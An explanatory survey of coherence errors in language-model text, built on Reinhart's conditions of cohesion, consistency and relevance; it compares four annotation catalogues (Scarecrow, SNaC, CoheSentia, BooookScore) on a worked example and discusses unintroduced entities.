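# Coherence errors in text generated by language models: cohesion, consistency and relevance

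## What makes a text coherent

A text is coherent when its sentences make sense together to a reader as a whole. Linguists began studying coherence seriously in the 1970s, when several of them asked whether there are rules for joining sentences, as there are rules of grammar within a sentence. The question now matters in practice because of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They almost always write grammatical sentences, but a long story or report from one of them may contradict itself, mention a person it hasn't introduced, or stray from its subject. To name these errors, we need some account of what a coherent text has that other strings of sentences lack.

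Fluent sentences, meaning ones whose grammar and style are in order, do not always form a coherent text. For example, nothing connects the sentences "The kettle is on the stove. Parliament rose in July. Her brother speaks Finnish. Copper conducts heat well." A text can also be coherent despite errors. "Yesterday I go to shop. Shop was close, so I comed home" has a mistake in nearly every phrase, but readers can still follow it.

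Fluency is a property of single sentences, while coherence is a property of the whole text, so researchers who want to measure one have to separate it from the other. *SNaC* (2022), a study of errors in machine-written summaries of stories, classifies bad grammar under "language errors", separately from coherence errors. In *COHESENTIA*, Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023) corrected the grammar and punctuation of 500 generated stories by hand before raters saw them, so that clumsy sentences would not lower the coherence scores.

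### Reinhart's three conditions

Both studies base their lists of errors on the work of the linguist Tanya Reinhart, who published *Conditions for Text-Coherence* in the journal *Poetics Today* in 1980. According to Reinhart, a text is coherent only if it meets three conditions: cohesion, consistency and relevance. Cohesion concerns form, consistency concerns logic, and relevance concerns what a sentence contributes in its context.

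**Cohesion** refers to the links between sentences. *Notes towards a Theory of Text Coherence* (Giora, 1985) quotes Reinhart's condition that two sentences are cohesive if they are "either referentially linked" or "linked by a semantic connector". In a referential link, the later sentence refers to a discourse entity (a person, thing or event) that the text has already introduced. *A Novel Computational Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023) gives the example "Dan is nice. Even Su likes him." A semantic connector is an expression that states how two sentences are related, as in "It was raining. So, we stayed inside."

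Reinhart added a restriction that the computational version leaves out. The shared referent counts only if it appears in the topic of the second sentence (what that sentence is about) or in an expression that sets its scene. Giora, in *Cognitive and Social Aspects of Coherence*, summarizes earlier work by the Czech linguist František Daneš, who had found several ways to connect sentences through their topics. A text can keep the same topic from one sentence to the next, or turn new information in one sentence into the topic of the following one. Its sentences can also take up parts of a larger theme, as when an encyclopedia entry on New Jersey goes from the coast to the climate to the cities.

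As an example of a violation, Reinhart used a text by the linguist Nils Erik Enkvist. It begins "I bought a Ford", then moves to the black car in which President Wilson rode down the Champs-Élysées, and then to Black English, discussions between presidents, the length of a week, and a cat on a mat. Each sentence picks up a word from the one before without referring to the same thing. For example, the black of the car and the Black of "Black English" share only their spelling.

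Here Reinhart parts company with Michael Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan, whose *Cohesion in English* (1976) gave the term its currency. They used "cohesion" for any lexical or grammatical item that helps readers take sentences as connected discourse, as *DECOR* (2024), a study of essays by learners of English, puts their definition. They counted five devices:

- Reference picks up something the text has mentioned: "Anna dropped the cup. It broke."
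- Substitution puts a stand-in word for an earlier one: "My knife is blunt. I need a sharper one."
- Ellipsis leaves out what the reader can supply: "Anna can swim. Ben can't."
- Conjunction states the connection: "The road was icy. So they walked."
- Lexical cohesion repeats a word or uses a related one: "Foxes are shy. A fox den is hard to find."

The last of these devices densely connects Enkvist's text, but the text is not cohesive by Reinhart's definition. From here on, "cohesion" has Reinhart's narrower sense.

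**Consistency** requires of the sentences that "they can be all true in the same state of affairs", given the assumptions about the world that readers share. Maimon and Tsarfaty's example of a violation is "My father is dead now. That's why he has decided to smoke a pipe". The pair is cohesive twice over, through "he" and through "that's why", but dead men decide nothing. (Agreement between a text and a source document, such as an article it summarizes, is a separate matter, and its name here is faithfulness.)

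The state of affairs a text describes need not be real. Abadi (1995), in *Coherence/Incoherence in stories by S.Y. Agnon*, discusses another of Enkvist's examples: "Grandmother died twenty years ago. I shall have lunch with her tomorrow." Enkvist considered the pair unacceptable in our world but possible in science fiction or a spiritualist universe, so he required only that the sentences fit a single possible world. In Agnon's "Fable of the Goat", a cave leads in a short walk from Europe to the Land of Israel and a goat's milk cures the sick, but the story meets this requirement because all of it follows the rules of legend.

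Shared assumptions also shift with the reader and the date. A post to a linguistics mailing list, *On what is coherence*, recalls a pair of texts that William Mann and Sandra Thompson published in 1983. In both, someone who loves to collect classic automobiles names a favorite. The texts are identical except that the favorite is an 1899 Duryea in one and a 1977 Toyota in the other, and Mann and Thompson found that they differed in coherence. The Toyota was six years old in 1983 but is nearly fifty now, so a reader today may see nothing wrong with that text.

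**Relevance** requires each sentence to relate to the topic of the whole text and to the situation in which someone writes or speaks it. This requirement goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Maimon and Tsarfaty illustrate a breach with a story about a laboratory accident. The narrator spills a chemical, and the professor rushes the narrator to the emergency bath. The next sentence is "He is a great musician." It is cohesive because the pronoun has a referent, and consistent because professors can be musicians, but it is irrelevant to the story.

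Giora argues that the topic of a text has to be something like a proposition, with a predicate as well as a subject ("Mary is clever"), under which the other sentences can fall. Suppose someone remarks that Mary is said to be a smart student, and the answer is that she has nice handwriting, lives with her uncle and sometimes dyes her hair. Every clause is about Mary, but the answer is incoherent, so a name alone is not enough to serve as the topic. Giora admits to having no procedure for deriving the topic from a text, which means that two people who judge the relevance of the same sentence may be working from different topics.

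### Too many links and too few

Links between sentences are not enough to make a text coherent. Giora's example begins "Mira lives near Rona. Rona has a moustache. She went on a trip yesterday", and then adds that yesterday was rainy. Each sentence takes its topic from the one before, as Reinhart requires. But the first sentence introduces Mira as the main topic and mentions Rona only to say where Mira lives, while the second is about Rona. Inserting "in addition" does not fix this.

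The same connector can appear in a coherent text and an incoherent one. Reinhart had a pair of sentences in which the first man lands on the moon and "at the same time" a boy in Alabama dies of untreated pneumonia. Readers immediately see the point, that a society able to land a man on the moon fails to treat a sick boy. Giora kept the connector but replaced the boy with a fly in an aunt's soup, and the point was lost. Real texts also provide evidence. In *Cohesion and Coherence Analyses of Extended Written Schizophrenic Discourse*, Watson Todd measured long texts by people with schizophrenia, whose writing often lacks coherence, and found them highly cohesive.

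This is all consistent with Reinhart's account, which also requires relevance. Texts with few links are a harder case because they raise the question of whether cohesion is necessary at all. *Coherence*, an entry in the Living Handbook of Narratology, retells the best-known example, which comes from Gillian Brown and George Yule. A doorbell rings in a couple's apartment. One of them says "There's the doorbell" and the other answers "I'm in the bath." The two remarks share no referent and no connector, but the answer is clear. Giora adds a newspaper column that opens with the thought that everyone builds a world of their own and continues with Kafka's Prague, the painter Nahum Gutman's Tel Aviv and the poet Natan Alterman's Jaffa. No sentence refers back to the previous one, yet readers can follow the column. Giora concludes that cohesion is a by-product of staying on a topic, since writers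 who do so tend to mention the same things repeatedly, which helps readers to identify the topic.

How serious this problem is depends on what counts as a link. Giora means explicit connectors, while Maimon and Tsarfaty also accept implicit links, where a discourse relation (a link of meaning such as cause, contrast or sequence) holds without a word to mark it. *Discourse Coherence*, a set of lecture slides by Kruijff-Korbayová (2004), shows that such a relation is part of what a text asserts. In its example, someone says, "John went to jail. He was caught embezzling funds from the pension plan." A listener can accept both sentences and still object that John went to jail for tax fraud. The listener is rejecting the causal relation, which the speaker implied without using the word "because".

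If unspoken relations count, both texts are cohesive, because the man in the bath is giving a reason for not opening the door and the newspaper column gives instances of its opening claim. But cohesion was supposed to be checkable on the surface of a text, and readers can see an unspoken relation only once they have made sense of the passage. Giora made the related complaint that readers have firm intuitions about coherence and none about cohesion, so nobody can refute a claim that some incoherent text is "cohesive".

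Ratings of machine-written stories suggest that cohesion matters more than Giora claims, though they don't settle the question. In CoheSentia, Maimon and Tsarfaty asked raters to explain why sentences seemed incoherent in stories by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The number of cohesion complaints about a story correlated with its final coherence score at −0.81, compared with −0.44 for relevance complaints. But the cohesion category included the complaint that a sentence's relation to the earlier ones "doesn't make sense", which covers much more than a missing pronoun or connector. Cohesion is still useful for finding errors, because an annotator can point to specific ones, such as a "she" that refers to nobody.

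### Breaches that readers accept

Writers break these conditions on purpose, and readers often accept it. Sometimes the writer only needs to mark the break. "Rona, by the way, has a moustache" reads better than the bare sentence because "by the way" announces a digression. Giora found the same device in a story by the Czech writer Ludvík Vaculík, which jumps between a bank and a family's pets. The narrator proposes to drop the bank and talk about pets, which are nicer, so the jump reads as part of the narration. Giora therefore defined a coherent text as one that is consistent and either keeps to its topic or marks its departures from it.

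Even marked digressions make a text harder to understand. In Giora's later experiments, people understood texts with digressions less accurately and with more effort than the same texts without them. But they found texts with novel analogies, a kind of digression, more pleasing than the plainer versions, so a writer may well choose to include such an analogy despite the loss in comprehension.

Consistency is harder to suspend. In Agnon's "To the Doctor", the narrator's wife shells peas into a pot. On the way out, the narrator stumbles because all the peas are scattered on the steps, and they have turned into lentils. Abadi reads the lentils, a traditional food of mourning, as a sign of the narrator's fear for a dying father, but still calls the story incoherent because it mixes the laws of two worlds without showing when it moves between them. So a passage can fail a condition of coherence,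 and the failure can be meaningful. Readers accept the change here largely because they trust Agnon, and would probably see it as a mistake in a story by a language model.

*Nonstandard Discourse and Its Coherence* (1993) drew on experimental writing and the speech of people with schizophrenia to argue that this trust, the reader's assumption that a text is coherent, is the only thing both necessary and sufficient for judging it coherent. Readers are certainly generous. Brown and Yule pointed to parents who find messages in a baby's babbling. But even willing readers reject the Mira and Rona text, and the assumption alone does little to explain why they reject it and accept the doorbell text. Readers' generosity does explain why CoheSentia's raters agreed with one another less about relevance than about cohesion. Maimon and Tsarfaty suspect that people differ in the links they supply to make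 a stray detail fit.

### Local and global coherence

Local coherence holds between neighboring sentences, and global coherence holds across a whole text. Local coherence does not guarantee global coherence, as an example from Giora shows: Ronit is never home, because she lives near school. School is the center of the children's social life. Uri has missed a lot of school this year, and has not come to tennis either. Orit, too, has stopped playing chess. Any two neighboring sentences in this example make a passable fragment, but the whole has no overall topic, because each step replaces the topic, moving from Ronit's social life to Uri's absences and then to children who give up their hobbies.

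The Dutch linguist Teun van Dijk proposed one test for global coherence. As Ulbaek describes it, the analyst repeatedly applies rules of reduction, producing a shorter abstract each time, until a single proposition remains that states the main topic. A coherent text has such a proposition, but any proposition drawn from the chain about Ronit would cover only part of it.

A text can also be coherent as a whole even when one sentence does not seem to follow from the last. In a poem about a pogrom, Hayim Nahman Bialik wrote: "The sun shone. The acacia bloomed. And the butcher slaughtered." The first two sentences seem to be about a spring day. The third does not fit that topic, so the reader has to go back and find a wider one that covers all three, the world's indifference to bloodshed. Someone who compared only adjacent sentences would mark the third as an error, although it contains the most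 important word in the passage.

### How a language model writes

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and its own output so far. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of an output x₁, …, xₙ given a prompt c is therefore the product of the terms P(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely token; for the CoheSentia stories it was mostly 0.7, with a limit of 256 tokens. No step checks for cohesion, consistency or relevance, so the output has these properties to the extent that training has made coherent continuations likely. Errors also persist. If a story calls the sister Anna on one page and Hanna on the next, both names are part of the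 input for every later token. Many current models write a plan or a draft before they answer and can correct errors there, but they generate the plan or draft in the same way as the answer.

### Terms for measuring errors

In span annotation, people mark the exact words that contain an error and name its type. The raw percentage of agreement is a poor guide to whether they mark the same things. Two annotators who each flagged 5 percent of sentences at random would agree on about 90 percent of them, because both would leave most sentences unflagged. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If annotators differ on 10 percent of sentences and would differ on 40 percent by chance, alpha is 0.75.

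Researchers test error-detection programs against human annotations. Precision is the share of the program's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the annotated errors that the program found. If annotators marked ten errors in a story and a program flags eight passages, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67, and falls toward the lower figure when they are far apart. Researchers can also test an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score a text or find its errors, in this way. A low score for the judge is hard to interpret where the annotators themselves disagree.

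## How researchers have catalogued coherence errors

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published four lists of error categories for annotators to use when marking texts: Scarecrow, SNaC, CoheSentia and BooookScore. The lists cover different kinds of text. CoheSentia bases its categories on Reinhart's three conditions, and BooookScore bases its categories on questions from confused readers. Scarecrow and SNaC combine some linguistics with a close look at the errors models made.

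### Starting from theory

Maimon and Tsarfaty built CoheSentia by turning Reinhart's conditions into complaints that people without linguistic training could understand. Three versions of GPT-3 wrote the 500 stories, which average 6.5 sentences, and GPT-3 also suggested the titles. The researchers trained seven raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and at least two of them read each story, one sentence at a time. The rater decided whether the new sentence was coherent, both in itself and with the story so far. If it wasn't, the rater picked one or more reasons:

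- **Cohesion:** the sentence doesn't make sense; it discusses an entity that the story hasn't introduced; its relation to the earlier sentences doesn't make sense.
- **Consistency:** it conflicts with earlier information; it conflicts with the rater's knowledge of the world.
- **Relevance:** it has nothing to do with the title; it has nothing to do with the story so far.
- **Other.**

Raters could not read ahead or change an earlier answer. Their answers therefore show where a reader first notices a problem, but a puzzling detail counts as an error even if the next sentence explains it.

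The reasons also overlap. One story, "The Unforgiving Road", describes a road for four sentences and then continues, "He also felt angry all the time with his friend". All three raters said that this sentence was irrelevant to the story so far and that it mentioned an entity that hadn't been introduced. Two also said its relation to the earlier sentences made no sense, one said it didn't fit the title, and one said it conflicted with earlier information. The raters gave five reasons for what is arguably one fault, a sudden switch to a man who hadn't been mentioned before.

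*DECOR* adapts this list to the essays of people learning English. Two professors who teach English as a foreign language judged 1,352 sentences, each with the text before it, from 100 essays written for the TOEFL exam. Three of their seven codes concern cohesion: the sentence has no connection in meaning to the context, it mentions an entity that is ambiguous or hasn't been introduced, or it lacks a discourse marker such as "for example". A fourth code covers contradictions of the earlier text. Two more cover irrelevance, one for sentences that have nothing to do with the context and one for sentences that are only tangential. The last code is for everything else, including "My pet fish is flying in the sky", which CoheSentia's raters could have called a conflict with their knowledge of the world.

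In DECOR, each error code has a matching repair. The annotator links the unintroduced entity to the context, adds the missing discourse marker or deletes the tangential sentence. A student who knows the name of the error therefore knows how to fix it. The standard is strict, and annotators sometimes add links that many readers would supply themselves. In one example, a student claims that advertisements are bad for consumers and continues, "They only show the good features of a product." The annotators' correction adds "For example" to the start of that sentence.

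### Fitting the list to the text

The researchers behind *SNaC* also began with Reinhart but shaped their categories around the errors they saw in summaries of books and films. The book summaries, about 35 sentences long, came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained for the purpose, in a large and a small size. A system based on BART, an older and much smaller model, wrote the film summaries from screenplays. Eleven crowd workers annotated 150 summaries, three workers to each, and three of the researchers annotated another ten. They worked through a summary two to four sentences at a time and marked about 9,600 spans in all, using seven types:

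- **New character without introduction:** a person appears with no background and no stated relation to the other characters. Famous people are exempt.
- **Missing reference to an event or object:** the wording implies that readers already know of something, as in "her husband's suicide" when no suicide has come up.
- **Abrupt scene transition:** the people or the setting change suddenly, or a scene breaks off when more seemed to be coming.
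- **Inconsistency:** the text contradicts something it said earlier.
- **Repetition:** the text gives the same content again.
- **Ungrammatical or nonsensical text.**
- **Unclear coreference:** readers can't tell whom or what a pronoun refers to.

Only the first four categories count as coherence errors. The other three are "language errors", which the researchers included so that workers could mark other faults. They put unclear pronouns in this group because these rarely stopped anyone from following the story. Characters have their own category because so many appeared without being introduced.

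Scarecrow covers shorter texts and a wider range of errors. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, gave four models the opening sentences of news articles and had them continue each with a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens. The models were a small and a large version of GPT-2, GPT-3, and Grover, which is the size of the large GPT-2 but was trained on news articles. For comparison, the researchers included the paragraphs the journalists had written. All the articles date from January 2020, so GPT-3 had not seen them in training and COVID-19 did not yet dominate the news.

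The researchers drafted their list from linguistic analysis and from errors they had observed. They then revised it over several pilot rounds, in which 30 crowd workers produced 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs. The aim was a list that an ordinary reader could use after an hour or two of training. In the main study ten workers annotated each of about 1,300 paragraphs and marked more than 41,000 spans. For every span, the worker chose one of ten types, rated its severity from 1 to 3 and explained the problem in a sentence or so. The types fall into three groups:

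- **Language errors:** Grammar and Usage; Off-Prompt, for text that is unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it; Redundant, for repetition; Self-Contradiction; and Incoherent, for text that is confusing but fits none of the other types.
- **Factual errors:** Bad Math; Encyclopedic, for statements the worker knows to be false, such as one that makes Justin Trudeau prime minister of Japan; and Commonsense, for breaches of everyday knowledge, such as having a dress stitched at a spa.
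- **Reader issues:** Needs Google, for claims a reader would have to look up, and Technical Jargon.

Dou and colleagues studied only single paragraphs, partly because longer texts would introduce narrative errors, which they left to later work. This helps explain why Scarecrow has no label for a character who appears without introduction.

*SNaC* goes further and argues that error lists made for open-ended generation, where there is no source document to summarize, are of no use for summaries. As evidence, the researchers gave GPT-3 the openings of three summaries and asked it to complete each as a 500-word story. The stories repeated themselves heavily, but they introduced almost no new characters and had no abrupt scene changes. Three stories are too few to establish a general difference, but a difference would make sense because a summary must fit a whole book's cast and plot into a page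 or two, while a storyteller can leave characters out.

### Starting from readers' questions

For *BOOOOKSCORE*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) first collected examples of confusing text and then named the types of error. They had GPT-4 write two summaries of each of 100 books published within the previous year, so its training data was unlikely to include existing summaries of them. The books averaged 190,000 tokens and GPT-4 could process only about 8,000 at a time, so a program split each book into chunks. For one summary, GPT-4 summarized the chunks separately and then merged the results. For the other, it updated a running summary as it went through the book.

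Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries without seeing the books. They highlighted anything that confused them and wrote a question about it, which gave 1,193 annotations. The researchers then sorted these by hand into eight types:

- **Entity omission:** the summary mentions a person, object or place but leaves out key details. ("Who is this mysterious man?")
- **Event omission:** it does the same with an event.
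- **Causal omission:** a reason or motive is missing. One reader asked why a character would know anything about the investigation in the story.
- **Discontinuity:** the narrative jumps in time or perspective.
- **Salience:** a detail contributes nothing to the main plot.
- **Language:** spelling, grammar or ambiguous wording.
- **Inconsistency:** the plot, a character or a theme contradicts itself.
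- **Duplication:** similar information appears twice.

Chang and colleagues deliberately set SNaC aside while sorting errors, because it was based on the errors of older, specially trained models. They still arrived at close counterparts of most of its categories, and the clear additions are causal omission and salience. This suggests that SNaC describes problems readers really have. However, the two lists are not fully independent, because Tanya Goyal was the first author of SNaC and a co-author of BooookScore.

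### How the categories fit Reinhart's conditions

The table sorts the categories from all four lists by the condition each error breaks. The CoheSentia column follows Maimon and Tsarfaty's grouping. SNaC ties new characters to cohesion, inconsistency to consistency, and scene transitions to both cohesion and relevance. The other placements follow from the published definitions, and some are debatable.

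| Condition | Scarecrow | SNaC | CoheSentia | BooookScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | None | New character; missing reference; abrupt scene transition (in part); unclear coreference | Sentence doesn't make sense; unintroduced entity; relation to earlier sentences doesn't make sense | Entity omission; event omission; discontinuity (in part) |
| Consistency | Self-Contradiction; Off-Prompt (if it contradicts the prompt); Commonsense | Inconsistency | Conflict with earlier information; conflict with world knowledge | Inconsistency |
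| Relevance | Off-Prompt (if it is unrelated to the prompt) | Abrupt scene transition (in part) | Irrelevant to title; irrelevant to earlier story | Salience; discontinuity (in part) |
| No clear place | Grammar and Usage; Redundant; Incoherent; Bad Math; Encyclopedic; Needs Google; Technical Jargon | Repetition; ungrammatical or nonsensical text | Other | Causal omission; Language; Duplication |

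Repetition is the most important category that doesn't fit under any of the three conditions. A sentence that repeats an earlier one meets all three, because it refers to the same things, is consistent with the earlier sentence and stays on topic. Repetition could count as a breach of relevance in a wide sense, because that condition is based on Grice's maxims, which include manner, the maxim that speakers should be brief. But CoheSentia's reasons don't include repetition.

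Causal omission is hard to classify for a similar reason. When a character seeks out someone with no obvious connection to an investigation, the sentence may be linked to the others, consistent with them and relevant to the plot, but the reader still wants to know why the character sought that person out.

Each list classifies errors of world knowledge differently. When the dead father decides to smoke a pipe, a CoheSentia rater would mark a consistency error, while a Scarecrow worker would probably choose Commonsense, which is a type of factual error. SNaC's instructions to workers group obvious commonsense errors with bad grammar. Scarecrow's Encyclopedic and Bad Math errors have less to do with coherence, because a text can be fully coherent and still name the wrong prime minister or get a sum wrong.

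Even the errors classified under cohesion don't all clearly belong there. "A mysterious man" is a good way to introduce a new character, and the sentence containing the phrase may be linked to the previous one through another character, which would make it cohesive by Reinhart's definition. The proofreader who asked who the man was wanted more information about him, and wasn't pointing out a missing link between sentences.

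### One passage under four lists

The differences are easier to see in a passage with several errors at once:

> Mara lived alone in the lighthouse. Tomas put down the letter. After the trial, nobody mentioned it. Mara's husband was asleep upstairs, as he was every night, and heard nothing. She lived there by herself. Lighthouses were first built in Egypt.

Scarecrow requires a prompt, so we assume that a person wrote the opening sentence as the prompt and a model wrote the rest. CoheSentia requires a title, so we use "The Lighthouse". The labels below follow the published definitions, but real annotators might well choose others.

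Under SNaC, Tomas is a new character without introduction, the letter is a missing reference, and the whole sentence is an abrupt scene transition. BooookScore has similar labels, but its entity omission label covers both people and objects, so it applies to both Tomas and the letter. The switch away from Mara is a discontinuity under BooookScore. A CoheSentia rater could choose both the unintroduced entity and the relation that doesn't make sense. A Scarecrow worker has no label for either Tomas or the letter and would have to mark the sentence as Off-Prompt or Incoherent, or leave it unmarked.

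**The trial, and "it".** "The trial" implies an event that readers should already know about. SNaC labels this a missing reference, and BooookScore labels it an event omission. In CoheSentia it is an unintroduced entity, if the rater considers a trial an entity. The pronoun is a separate problem, because "it" could refer to either the letter or the trial. SNaC labels this unclear coreference and BooookScore labels it ambiguous wording, so both class it as a language error. DECOR counts it as a cohesion error, because its code for entities includes ambiguous ones.

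The husband is new, but "Mara's husband" states his relation to a known character, so he satisfies SNaC's rule on introductions. However, he sleeps upstairs every night, which contradicts the statement that Mara lives alone. SNaC, CoheSentia and BooookScore all have a label for this contradiction. In Scarecrow it counts as Off-Prompt, because Dou and colleagues reserve Self-Contradiction for cases where the model contradicts its own text. If the model had also written the opening sentence, the contradiction would count as Self-Contradiction. The passage also says he "heard nothing" but mentions no noise for him to hear. A careful reader might mark this smaller gap as a missing event, but many would not notice it.

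**"She lived there by herself."** This repeats the opening and contradicts the sentence about the husband. SNaC and BooookScore have labels for both faults. CoheSentia has one for the contradiction, but a rater could only mark the repetition as "Other". In Scarecrow the contradiction is now a Self-Contradiction, because the model wrote both sentences. Redundant might also fit the repetition, but workers are supposed to mark the earlier mention too, and here that is in the prompt.

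**Egypt.** This sentence is about the history of lighthouses, which has no bearing on Mara. In CoheSentia it is irrelevant to the story but not to the title. In BooookScore it is a salience error. A DECOR annotator would probably call it tangential and delete it. A Scarecrow worker could mark it Off-Prompt, or mark the claim itself Needs Google. SNaC has no category for an irrelevant fact, and the nearest one, abrupt scene transition, fits poorly because there is no new scene.

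All four lists therefore have a label for the error involving the husband, but they differ on the letter, the repetition and Egypt. The number of errors is also uncertain, because Mara's marriage produces two contradictions, one when the husband appears and one when she is alone again, but deleting the sentence about the husband would remove both.

The studies also usually report different statistics. Dou and colleagues mainly measured the share of the text that marked spans cover, so a long irrelevant sentence counts for more than an unexplained name. Chang and colleagues' score is the share of sentences without any error. Five of the six sentences here have at least one error, so the score is about 17 percent, no matter how many errors each sentence contains. Error rates from these studies can't be compared directly with one another.

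### What theory and readers each miss

A list of errors derived from theory can omit one that models often make. SNaC found that repetition was the main fault in the GPT-3 stories it examined, but CoheSentia, which also catalogues errors in GPT-3 stories, has no category for it. The comparison is rough, because SNaC's stories were several times longer, and Maimon and Tsarfaty, who created CoheSentia, varied settings that discourage a model from repeating words. They acknowledge that their list may not cover everything a model gets wrong, because it is based on Reinhart's conditions for coherence in human language.

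Theory also produces broad categories, such as "The relation between this sentence and previous ones doesn't make sense", which could describe a missing cause, a jump to another scene or a badly chosen "therefore". Each of these needs a different repair. Such a list has the advantage of not depending on a sample of errors. If raters have a label for contradiction and hardly use it, as happened with the learners' essays in *DECOR*, this suggests that the essays contain few contradictions. If a list is drawn only from observed errors, a type absent from the sample has no label, and annotators who later meet it have to force it into another category.

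The error types in catalogues based on readers' annotations depend on the texts those readers were given. Chang and colleagues note that their eight types come only from summaries by GPT-4. They might have defined salience differently for a collection of essays, which has no "main plot" for details to contribute to. Scarecrow includes an Incoherent label for errors that don't fit its other types, and Dou and colleagues encourage later researchers to merge or refine the types.

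A more basic limit is that readers can only report the errors they notice. They may miss a contradiction between two distant sentences because they have forgotten the earlier one. In the BooookScore study, each proofreader read different summaries, so no second reader could catch what the first had missed.

Readers can also be confused when the text isn't at fault. In Scarecrow, workers marked the two reader issues, Needs Google and Technical Jargon, more in the journalists' paragraphs than in those of any model. Real news is full of names and figures that readers can't verify, which isn't a defect. The proofreaders' questions are similarly ambiguous. The novel may not identify the mysterious man either, in which case the summary is right not to, but the proofreaders had no access to the book. Their annotations show that a reader wanted to know something, but someone still has to judge whether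 the summary should have included it.

### Newer catalogues

The four lists describe news paragraphs, short stories and plot summaries from models that are now several generations old. The best newer catalogue for general prose is in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to find out what people mean by "slop", a popular word for low-quality writing that seems to come from an AI system. They surveyed 19 experts in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy, and reduced the answers to a set of codes. Five professional copy-editors tried out the codes and discussed them, and three of them then marked spans in a larger collection of texts.

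The collection has 150 news articles and 100 short answers to search queries. The articles include human originals as well as versions by Claude, GPT-4o and o1-pro, some of them from prompts that told the model to avoid typical signs of AI writing. Five other model configurations, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, wrote the answers. After the editors' discussion there were seven codes:

- **Density:** how much content the text has for its length.
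- **Relevance:** whether the content suits the task or prompt.
- **Factuality:** false or fallacious claims.
- **Bias:** a one-sided or otherwise unsuitable perspective.
- **Structure:** repetition and formulaic sentence patterns.
- **Coherence:** poor sentence structure or organization.
- **Tone:** unsuitable style, including wordiness, needlessly difficult vocabulary and unnatural phrasing.

Relevance and repetition correspond well to categories in the older lists. For example, all three editors marked a passage on surgery in the Roman Empire and the Renaissance as irrelevant, and all three marked an article for explaining twice where to find a "secret code" near a sell-by date. "Coherence" is only one of seven codes, and its meaning is much narrower than Reinhart's. There is no separate code for contradictions or for mentions of people and things that the text never introduces. The survey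 asked what makes a text slop, and people may not think of a contradiction as slop, so the lack of a separate code doesn't mean that newer models had stopped making such errors.

Other recent work fills some of these gaps, but not with a general catalogue of errors. *Lost in Stories* (2026) classifies contradictions, but only in long fiction. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) lists nine kinds of damage, including contradiction, reversed cause and effect, broken transitions, topic drift and repetition, which researchers insert into sound text to test automatic measures of quality. Because they insert the damage themselves, they know what is wrong with each text without asking a reader. But the list also includes shuffled words, which would be a strange error for a current model, so it shouldn't be read as a description of the errors models make.

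*ReportLogic* (2026), a study of the long reports that AI systems write after researching a question, comes closest to matching Reinhart's conditions for factual prose. One of its criteria, internal consistency, covers conflicting figures, shifting definitions and changes of stance. Another is whether the report explains new concepts and terms when it introduces them. An undefined term in a report is like an unannounced character in a story, and neither Scarecrow nor the slop codes have a specific label for undefined terms. Annotators could use these criteria to mark individual errors, but in *ReportLogic* a judge uses them to decide which of two whole reports is better.

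## People, objects and events that were never introduced

To mark a person or thing as unintroduced, an annotator needs to know what counts as an introduction. In "Arthur owns a dog. The dog has a red collar", the phrase "a dog" introduces a discourse entity, and "the dog" refers back to it. The second sentence could also begin with "It". Schuster and Linzen (2022) write in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* that, in many theories of how people follow such references, readers keep a mental file on each entity. They open a new file when they read "a dog" and return to an existing one when they read "the dog" or "it". If no such file exists, the reader wonders which dog the writer means.

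### When "a dog" introduces nothing

An indefinite phrase such as "a dog" doesn't always open a file. Each of these pairs is odd:

- **Negation:** "Arthur doesn't own a dog. It has a red collar."
- **"Fail to":** "Arthur failed to find a dog. It has a red collar."
- **"Doubt":** "I doubt that Arthur owns a dog. It has a red collar."
- **"Want":** "Arthur wants to buy a dog. It has a red collar."

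Negation and "fail to" rule the dog out, while "doubt" and "want" leave open whether there is one, so in all four cases "it" has nothing to refer to. If Arthur "managed to find" a dog, or the speaker "knows" that he owns one, the same continuation is fine.

The rule has exceptions. The pair with "want" makes sense if Arthur has a particular dog in mind, perhaps one he saw at a shelter. Negated sentences can work the same way. Schuster and Linzen's example "Mary didn't find a mistake. It was in the footnote" makes sense if there was one specific mistake that Mary missed. Readers rarely interpret such a sentence this way unless the context suggests it.

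Other words also limit how far a reference can reach. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) discusses "every" and "if". After "Every farmer worked in the field", the next sentence can't begin "He dreamed of the harvest", because no single farmer has been introduced. In "If John owns a donkey, he beats it", the pronoun can refer to the donkey, but a new sentence can't go on to describe how big it is. A denial can even make a later pronoun acceptable, as in "Either there was no manuscript, or the librarian hid it". An annotator therefore has to check whether the earlier text established the thing's existence, and for which sentences, rather than just search for the noun.

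### Four kinds of error

In the strict sense, the error is to mention something as if readers could identify it when neither the earlier text nor their general knowledge lets them. The catalogues also include a looser kind, in which the text introduces something properly but leaves out details that readers need. Together they cover four kinds of case:

- **A character without introduction.** A GPT-3 summary of *A Tale of Two Cities* in *SNaC* opens a scene with "In court, Mr. Darnay is accused of treason", and readers have not met Mr. Darnay. A human summary of the same novel introduces "a young Frenchman, named Charles Darnay".
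- **An event or object treated as already known.** In the same GPT-3 summary, Miss Manette wants to travel to France and restore her father "to life". Nothing earlier suggests that he is ill or that people think he is dead.
- **An entity or event without needed detail.** In a GPT-4 summary that Chang and colleagues collected, two characters go on a mission to find someone called Caeli. One is captured and the other escapes, and a proofreader asked what had happened to Caeli.
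- **A pronoun with no clear referent.** Maimon and Tsarfaty give the example "John hid Bill's car keys. It was drunk."

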